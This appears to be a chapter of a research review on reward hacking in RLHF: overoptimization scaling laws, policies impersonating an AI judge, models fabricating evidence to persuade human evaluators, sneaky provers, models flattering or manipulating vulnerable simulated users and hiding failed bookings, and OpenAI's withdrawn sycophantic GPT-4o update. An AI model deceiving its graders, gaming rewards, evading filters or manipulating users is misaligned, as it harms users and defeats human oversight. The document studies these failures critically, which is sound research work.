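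Human judgments are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human raters. This "gold" standard, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized policies against them, and measured how the gold score changed.

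They expressed the result in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ selection, the average gold score was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and the initial policy's average score is 0. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ selection reaches its highest gold score, 1, at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 outputs. Keeping the best of 60,000 would give a gold score of only about 0.66. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.

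Random error in the reward model would not alone explain the decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of quality, each additional point of reward-model score brings two-thirds of a point of quality on average. Quality then rises less than the score, but it still rises with more optimization. Gao and colleagues infer that the error must have had some other distribution, or that some other mechanism was involved.

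They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to overoptimize faster. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. If exploiting a grader mainly required understanding it better, one might expect the larger policy to do it more. This is weak evidence because it involves only two sizes of policy from the GPT-3 era.

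These experiments treat the gold model's judgment as the truth, so they can reveal only artifacts. If the gold model had inherited a blind spot from InstructGPT's raters, a policy that exploited it would appear to have improved.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model of training, the gain in true reward is at most

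$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across outputs, and $p$ is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs and provide no information about any others. In this model, outputs have independent, normally distributed rewards, and the best of $N$ such outputs exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises that limit by only about 40%.

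Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A formula of this form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. The formula suggests that developers should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. But the theory covers only random labeling mistakes, so it does not protect against a bias that raters share.

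### The robot hand

The best-known example of a policy exploiting a human blind spot comes from a robot trained to pick things up. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems, attributes the failure to people seeing the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

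The raters approved of a robot hand that was holding nothing, so this was a human blind spot. More judgments probably wouldn't have helped, because raters were already making new comparisons as the robot improved, and anyone watching from the same angle would have rewarded the trick again.

OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators", but the robot didn't need to know it had evaluators. Its training began with random movements and reinforced whatever earned reward. The episode is therefore evidence that a policy can exploit people's errors without knowing about them. It is a single anecdote, though, and neither account reports how often it happened.

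### A language-model judge

Policies also learn to exploit language models that act as judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the share of favorable votes. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

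Reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined. The policy started inserting remarks in which it impersonated the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. It also adopted authoritative language, relied heavily on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

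The researchers then added a critic, the same model with a different prompt, which argued against each solution before the judge voted. If the solver's reward was $r$, the critic's was $1-r$, so the critic gained by exposing flaws the judge might have missed.

With debate, the judge's verdicts remained a reliable guide to the right answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

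The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments, it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favored wordiness. Debate worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, though this limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by disabling its reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in a further round made up for some of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

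How much of this carries over to people depends on the trick. A solution that declares the judge convinced probably wouldn't convince a person. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, complain that the critic's capital letters and its talk of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" are silly. Their reaction is an informal version of the human check, and it suggests that these tricks exploit errors specific to the judge. A confident argument that skips steps is more likely than these tricks to work on a person who has little time to check it.

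Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A fixed judge can reward the same trick indefinitely, whereas people may learn to recognize it. But training on human feedback usually uses a reward model that stays fixed for long stretches, so what people learn has no effect until developers collect new comparisons.

It is less clear whether debate would protect human judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training, unlike a person judging an advanced AI system. In the first experiments with human judges that they review, debate did not significantly improve accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were instances of GPT-4.

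### Length, formatting, tone and flattery

Other features that training amplifies come partly from the reward model's errors and partly from people's blind spots. For example, people may slightly prefer long answers, and a reward model may learn to favor them more than people do.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how much people and reward models each prefer longer summaries. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people to choose between the original and the edited version. These people chose the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The drop was about 8 percentage points for people and 20 for the reward model. By this rough measure, people's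 preference for length accounts for two-fifths of the reward model's. The share could be smaller, because some of the edits that shortened a summary may have removed something useful.

Summary length explained only a small part of the gains from training. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the best policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before.

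A reward model can also favor longer responses when nothing in its training labels favors them. Wu reversed half the labels in a preference dataset at random, which left no information about what people preferred. A reward model trained on these labels still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. When Wu used this model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the scores it gave the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve.

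The evidence on formatting and confident tone in the debate experiments comes from a language model judge, not people. When Kenton and colleagues allowed critiques of up to 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. The result doesn't separate the effect of this style from that of the extra words, or show how much people share the judge's preference.

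Raters clearly contribute to the preference for flattery, since Sharma and colleagues found a bias toward a user's own views already in the human comparisons that reward models learn from. Shapira and colleagues scored answers with public reward models but didn't ask people to rate the same answers, so their results don't show whether the reward models exaggerated the raters' preference.

### What the raters' choices record

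The human check depends on approval being stable enough to measure. Wu's choice-blindness experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is. When a response people had rejected was presented as their choice, they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the explanation page showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

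Only 21% of the 200 explanations that people gave after a swap clearly described the response they had originally rejected. Another 34.5% matched the response they had chosen, even though these people did not report the swap, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. The remaining 9% pointed out the swap. So people often remembered something of their real reasons.

The swap came after each choice, so the experiment does not show that the recorded choices were wrong. Ordinary raters also don't usually have to justify their choices on a page that shows only one response. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unreliable. A human check therefore needs many judgments, and even many judgments don't remove the biases people share.

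A reward model can learn the wrong preference even from sound choices, because a comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred an output. The policy being trained usually writes the outputs that raters compare, so its tendencies influence what the reward model learns. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model to exploit this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to give either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor response that didn't.

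OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the responses in place of human raters. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. Neither result reflects a preference for the word itself. When two responses had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

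Reinforcement learning then increased the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. With best-of-$n$ selection, the same method also amplified sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and stated wishes for self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues found that existing techniques for making feedback training more robust couldn't fully solve the problem without making the responses worse.

The human check could miss this failure, because people approve of the biased responses, which are better than the alternatives. To detect the bias, developers would have to already suspect it and compare responses of equal quality with and without it. Even reward models with no preference for "AI" made the word more common in best-of-$n$ selection, because the better responses contained it.

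The researchers built the link between quality and bias into the model, so the experiment shows that feedback training would amplify such a link, but not that models create one on their own. A model that understood how raters choose might create one on purpose, by doing its best work only when the result also promoted something it favored. But the model in the experiment didn't need to understand raters, and a link that arose by accident in ordinary training data could have the same effect.

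## Experiments in which models became more convincing but not more correct

Wen and colleagues had people judge models' outputs on question-answering and programming tasks, before and after feedback training. They wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody intended it to, which they call "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended"). They argue that researchers in earlier studies of misleading models had produced the behavior on purpose, through prompts, training data or rewards designed to be gamed.

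### Two tasks and three rewards

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers gave each question two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Several people with no time limit had decided which was right. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to imitate 531 examples of such answers and arguments. For programming, they used a DeepSeek coding model of the same size.

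The researchers tried two reward models on the questions. The task-specific one was trained on the verdicts of people who judged answers and their accompanying arguments with no time limit. The general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and choose between two models' replies. For programming, the reward was the proxy described earlier, given for passing the two simplest tests. They counted a test as simple if many of the base policy's programs passed it.

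The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge the answers to the questions. These judges had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The researchers had started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly in a trial phase, including some who agreed with whatever the model said. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

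Each judge used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to rate their confidence that the output was right. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as disapproval.

### Approval rose and judgment got worse

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each setting and compared the models before and after training:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluator error | False positive rate |
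|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, from about 52% to about 50%, on questions where guessing would give 50%.

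The evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, but they would have made fewer if approval had risen because the model explained right answers better. The false positive rates before and after training can be compared fairly because the researchers calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both times.

Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, including between 71% and 76% of those who judged answers and nine of the ten who judged programs, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people. With only ten people, the programming result is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049). The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

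Training also affected how sure people were of their mistakes. On the questions, more people judged wrong answers to be right with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew how hard the problems were.

### How wrong outputs won approval

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would get more money, and supported it with fabricated quotations from the passage that gave figures for gains to the British, American and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Even if the quotations had been real, national economic gains would not have shown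 that publishers earned more.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. The base policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, the model argued for a single answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were more often subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

Wrong programs from the base policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the base policy's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. And they contained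 less code that crashes on unusual inputs, which evaluators often looked for first. This was an improvement in itself, but it left evaluators with fewer clues that something else was wrong.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, which it never saw in training. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, evaluators also wrote easy tests, and a program that handles one set of easy inputs will probably handle another. The researchers did not vary what the model believed about its evaluators, so the experiment can't show whether the model was predicting their tests or had only learned to write programs that pass easy ones.

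They did examine the model's internal activations, using a small classifier called a probe. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance) in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger. On the model trained with the easy tests, the probe did little better than chance. This would be expected if the model had no internal representation of its programs being wrong, but the probe may also have been measuring the wrong thing.

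### Training on true correctness

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a perfect reward, given for the right answer to a question or for a program that passed every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. So how much more convincing reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs depends on what it rewards, and the flat correctness in the main experiment was not simply the result of broken training code.

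The comparison is fairly clean for programming, because the main change was that the reward used all the tests instead of two. Evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched the truth. The comparison is harder to interpret for the questions, because the perfect reward in this control depended only on which answer the model chose. This removed the reward for persuasive arguments along with the reward for wrong answers. The model's arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators often marked them "unsure", which counted as disapproval. A cleaner test would have rewarded the model for both being right and arguing well.

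Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested both kinds of reward on grade-school mathematics, using OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

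Evaluators can therefore make more mistakes even when training does not reward a model for persuading anyone. Hard-to-read code may also explain some of the errors in the programming experiment. But if the code were only hard to read, evaluators should have been unsure about it, and they instead approved more of it.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model (the "prover") against a much smaller one (the "verifier"), which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover played one of two roles. In the helpful role its task was to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role to write incorrect ones that did. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward was

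$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover lost as much reward for a convincing but wrong solution as it gained for an equally convincing correct one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the provers' latest solutions, and the verifiers became harder to fool.

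In the main human study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments, counting four people whom the researchers excluded for doing no better than chance. Over successive rounds, participants judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the base policy's and correct much more often, though not as often as when correctness was the only reward. So rewarding a model for being convincing doesn't have to make people worse judges if the reward also depends on a trusted answer key, but developers often lack one.

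### What the model and the grader could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment by Wen and colleagues and found that the models were not given most of the information they needed. During training, the policy received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these excerpts as too short to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

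When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that within each run, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The base policy already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, which required a newer policy with a longer context window, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

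Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, but they report that "reward hacking", which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, had disappeared. That definition excludes a model whose arguments grew more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and the important change was in what people believed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people would have approved more of the newer model's wrong answers.

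A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately built the flaws into the reward models to simulate people who don't have time to check a long document. They never prompted or trained the model to deceive, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they point out that truncating long inputs is common in training software. A commenter objects that the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice, and that other researchers cite it as a natural example of the problem.

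The critics are right that this setup is not ordinary, since a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the passage from both the model and its grader. The question-answering result still supports a narrower point. When a model can't work out the right answer and its grader can't check, training makes the model better at arguing for whatever answer it picked, and its arguments also persuade people who were not part of the training. As in the history example, the model does better by bluffing when it doesn't know the answer. The evaluators had the whole passage, but they had only three minutes, and most people need about fifteen to read 5,000 tokens.

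If the critics' estimate is right, it is a little puzzling that correctness on the questions also rose in the control with a perfect reward. The gains may have come from the few questions that could be answered from the excerpt, or from hints in the wording of the answers.

The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the experiment with the problems fixed. The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the flaw into the reward themselves. Their reward checked only two easy tests, which made it easy to exploit. A reward model trained on thousands of careful human verdicts might be harder to exploit.

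These results also come from models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model would find the right answer more often and so gain less from misleading evaluators, but it would probably also argue more convincingly when it was wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't test larger models or more expert evaluators.

### Training a model to mislead

The sneaky prover in the mathematics experiment was trained to mislead. Early in training, its solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones typically had a single flaw in otherwise sound reasoning. In one late example, two people need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The prover divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each person owes $100. The right number is three gallons, or $75 each.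 Someone who checks that the steps follow from one another, but doesn't check the division, will accept the prover's answer.

Kirchner and colleagues report that people's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell from round to round, although the prover had trained only against the verifier. This is weak evidence that tricks learned against a model carry over to people, because it comes from an early pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so their accuracy could have fallen because they were getting tired of the task, not because the solutions had become more deceptive. The researchers call the pilot "potentially flawed", and the main study did not include sneaky solutions.

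The prover was also prompted to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out, and was warned that it would get negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. So the experiment tests what a model can learn to do when instructed to, not what ordinary feedback training produces.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds when it was about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by pretraining compute, but not when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, knowing how the verifier errs helped the prover to exploit it, but a prover doesn't resemble its human judges in this way.

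They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, not for correctness, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. The prover learned to exploit the verifier, and the researchers ended each round once its accuracy in training fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the results slowed this drop in later rounds, but in the same flawed pilot, people judged the later solutions no more accurately than the earlier ones.

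### More answers, and more errors to miss

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared existing models from several families. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models tuned to follow instructions, partly with human feedback, were much more likely to give plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often overlooked the errors, including on questions that people find difficult. At every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the models made some mistakes and people couldn't be counted on to catch them.

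These models had become more correct overall, so they don't show approval rising while correctness stays flat. People can also miss more errors because there are more of them, even if the errors are no more convincing. Suppose an early model avoids 60 of 100 hard questions and gets 20 of the rest wrong, and a later one answers all 100 and gets 50 wrong. If people overlook 30% of each model's wrong answers, they miss 6 errors from the first and 15 from the second, although the second also gives 30 more right answers. Raters who prefer an attempt to an admission of ignorance would push a model in this direction even if it learned nothing about which errors they miss.

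The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the later models differed in size, data and several kinds of tuning. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain and stresses a different finding, that larger models do better on hard tasks but become less reliable on simple ones. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that asking users to catch the errors is not a solution, because people rely on models too much.

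Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and even those models are now two years old.

### Indifference to truth and simulated audiences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean statements made without regard to whether they are true. Liars, by contrast, have to keep track of the truth to avoid it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the idea to language models and introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to the truth of what it asserts. It reports that RLHF made models significantly more indifferent. The question-answering model that saw only a tenth of each passage fits Frankfurt's description well, since it usually lacked the information to determine whether the answer it defended was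 right.

The paper distinguishes four forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the assistant answers that it passed its last inspection. The answer may be true, and a rater who checks the facts will find nothing wrong, but the buyer is misled. A standard that only marks statements true or false, like the answer keys in the experiments above, would miss this. Prompting the models to reason step by step increased both paltering and empty rhetoric. These findings describe what the models said and don't by themselves show that people found it convincing.

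El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over audiences in simulated competitions between sellers, election candidates and social media accounts. In the sales simulation, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. In the election simulation, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

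The last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, but it doesn't show whether the starting rate was, say, 1% of posts or 20%. For the same reason, the larger percentage increase in deception doesn't show that deception grew more than sales did. The figures also don't show that deception caused the gains, since a model that learns to write livelier posts might invent more facts as a side effect.

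The competitions were simulated, so no real customer, voter or reader was deceived. The models learned what works on a simulated audience, and a person who knows the product or the candidate might reject a claim that such an audience accepts.

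## Models trained on their users' approval

Most of the raters described so far judged answers to other people's questions, usually for pay. Developers can also train a model on the reactions of its users, who give a thumbs-up, a heart or a vote for free. These raters are the people the model should serve. They judge an answer as soon as they read it, often before they can find out whether it was right or wise to follow. They also differ from one another in ways that show in their messages to the model.

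Training on users' approval matters for the claim that models exploit what they know about their raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the hired rater who will score its output, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. A user's messages, and any notes the model keeps from earlier conversations, give it some information about the person who will react. In the history example, this kind of information let a model bluff only to careless raters.

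Users also tend to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers (p < 0.001 in both). The paper also reports that such answers could worsen people's judgment, so a higher rating didn't mean the answer had served them better. The covariance account of sycophancy implies that strong optimization can turn even a small lead in reward into a strong tendency.

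### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model would learn from users' feedback, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes an urge, such as gambling or drinking, to a chatbot therapist | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
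| The user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| The user asks about a political topic | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

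In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model took the user's perspective and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimization then made replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The next round used the updated model.

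The harmful behaviors appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, even though they went against the model's safety training and the model could find them only by random sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is good at picking out small changes that raise the reward for harmless replies, which would let a model reach a rare exploit gradually. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

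The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward the same things. They acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that lead to better ratings. They argue that it is enough for the problem to arise in plausible situations, and that a small share of real users probably do give such feedback.

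### Two users in a hundred

The therapy conversations were the least realistic in how users responded to encouragement, since many people who seek help would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only a minority of users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

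An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the other 2% rate good advice 5 and encouragement 9. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average rating of 7.94, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers gets 8.02. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the extra 0.08. But the minority rates encouragement 4 points higher than good advice, so training can reinforce encouragement in conversations with them without changing how the model treats anyone else.

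The model could tell the groups apart by a short profile of each user, presented as its memory of that person. Profiles of users in the minority included a trait that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. One described an IT manager who is struggling to quit smoking and "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". When the researchers gave the trained model two almost identical profiles that differed only in such traits, it behaved harmfully toward one user and appropriately toward the other.

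Feedback alone can therefore teach a model to reserve a harmful behavior for the users who will reward it. But the model barely had to infer anyone's weakness, because the profile nearly stated it. Williams and colleagues add that the targeting persists when the profiles don't describe the minority as gullible, and that the exact difference between the groups doesn't matter. This makes the result more general but weakens the case that the model was reasoning about gullibility. If any consistent difference is enough, the model only needs to associate that difference with reward, much as it could learn to bluff after short questions.

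The researchers also asked a model trained with a 10% minority to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The reasoning changed when they gave the same user different traits. It almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, and often included plans to manipulate or deceive users for their own good. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" because the model found justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Reasoning that refers to the user's traits is some evidence of explicit rater modeling. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its reply, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

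### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. Scores often stayed the same after training on user feedback, including when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger a behavior aimed at a few people.

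The other remedy was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a filter to catch, and a user may take it for advice.

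In the therapy and political conversations, the filter could detect the trained model's harmful replies. The model had still learned to give them from borderline examples that the filter let through. A developer could still have noticed something wrong, because the filter was rejecting a large share of the model's conversations.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

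The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

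OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. In a trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. Users' approval had also influenced the model's training, so a trial that measured approval couldn't reveal that the model had learned to win it in the wrong way.

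OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when users' reactions look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that such tests could still miss flattery aimed at a small group of users.

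OpenAI's accounts show that the company added a reward based on user feedback, that the resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic and that people in the trial liked it, but they don't isolate the effect of that reward. OpenAI writes only that the changes "may have played a part", and neither account describes retraining the model without one of them. It's also unclear how new the signal was, because the shorter account describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down as part of how OpenAI teaches its models.

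The accounts also don't show whether the model adapted its flattery to what it knew about each user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The accounts describe a model from early 2025, so they don't show how sycophantic the models of late 2026 are.
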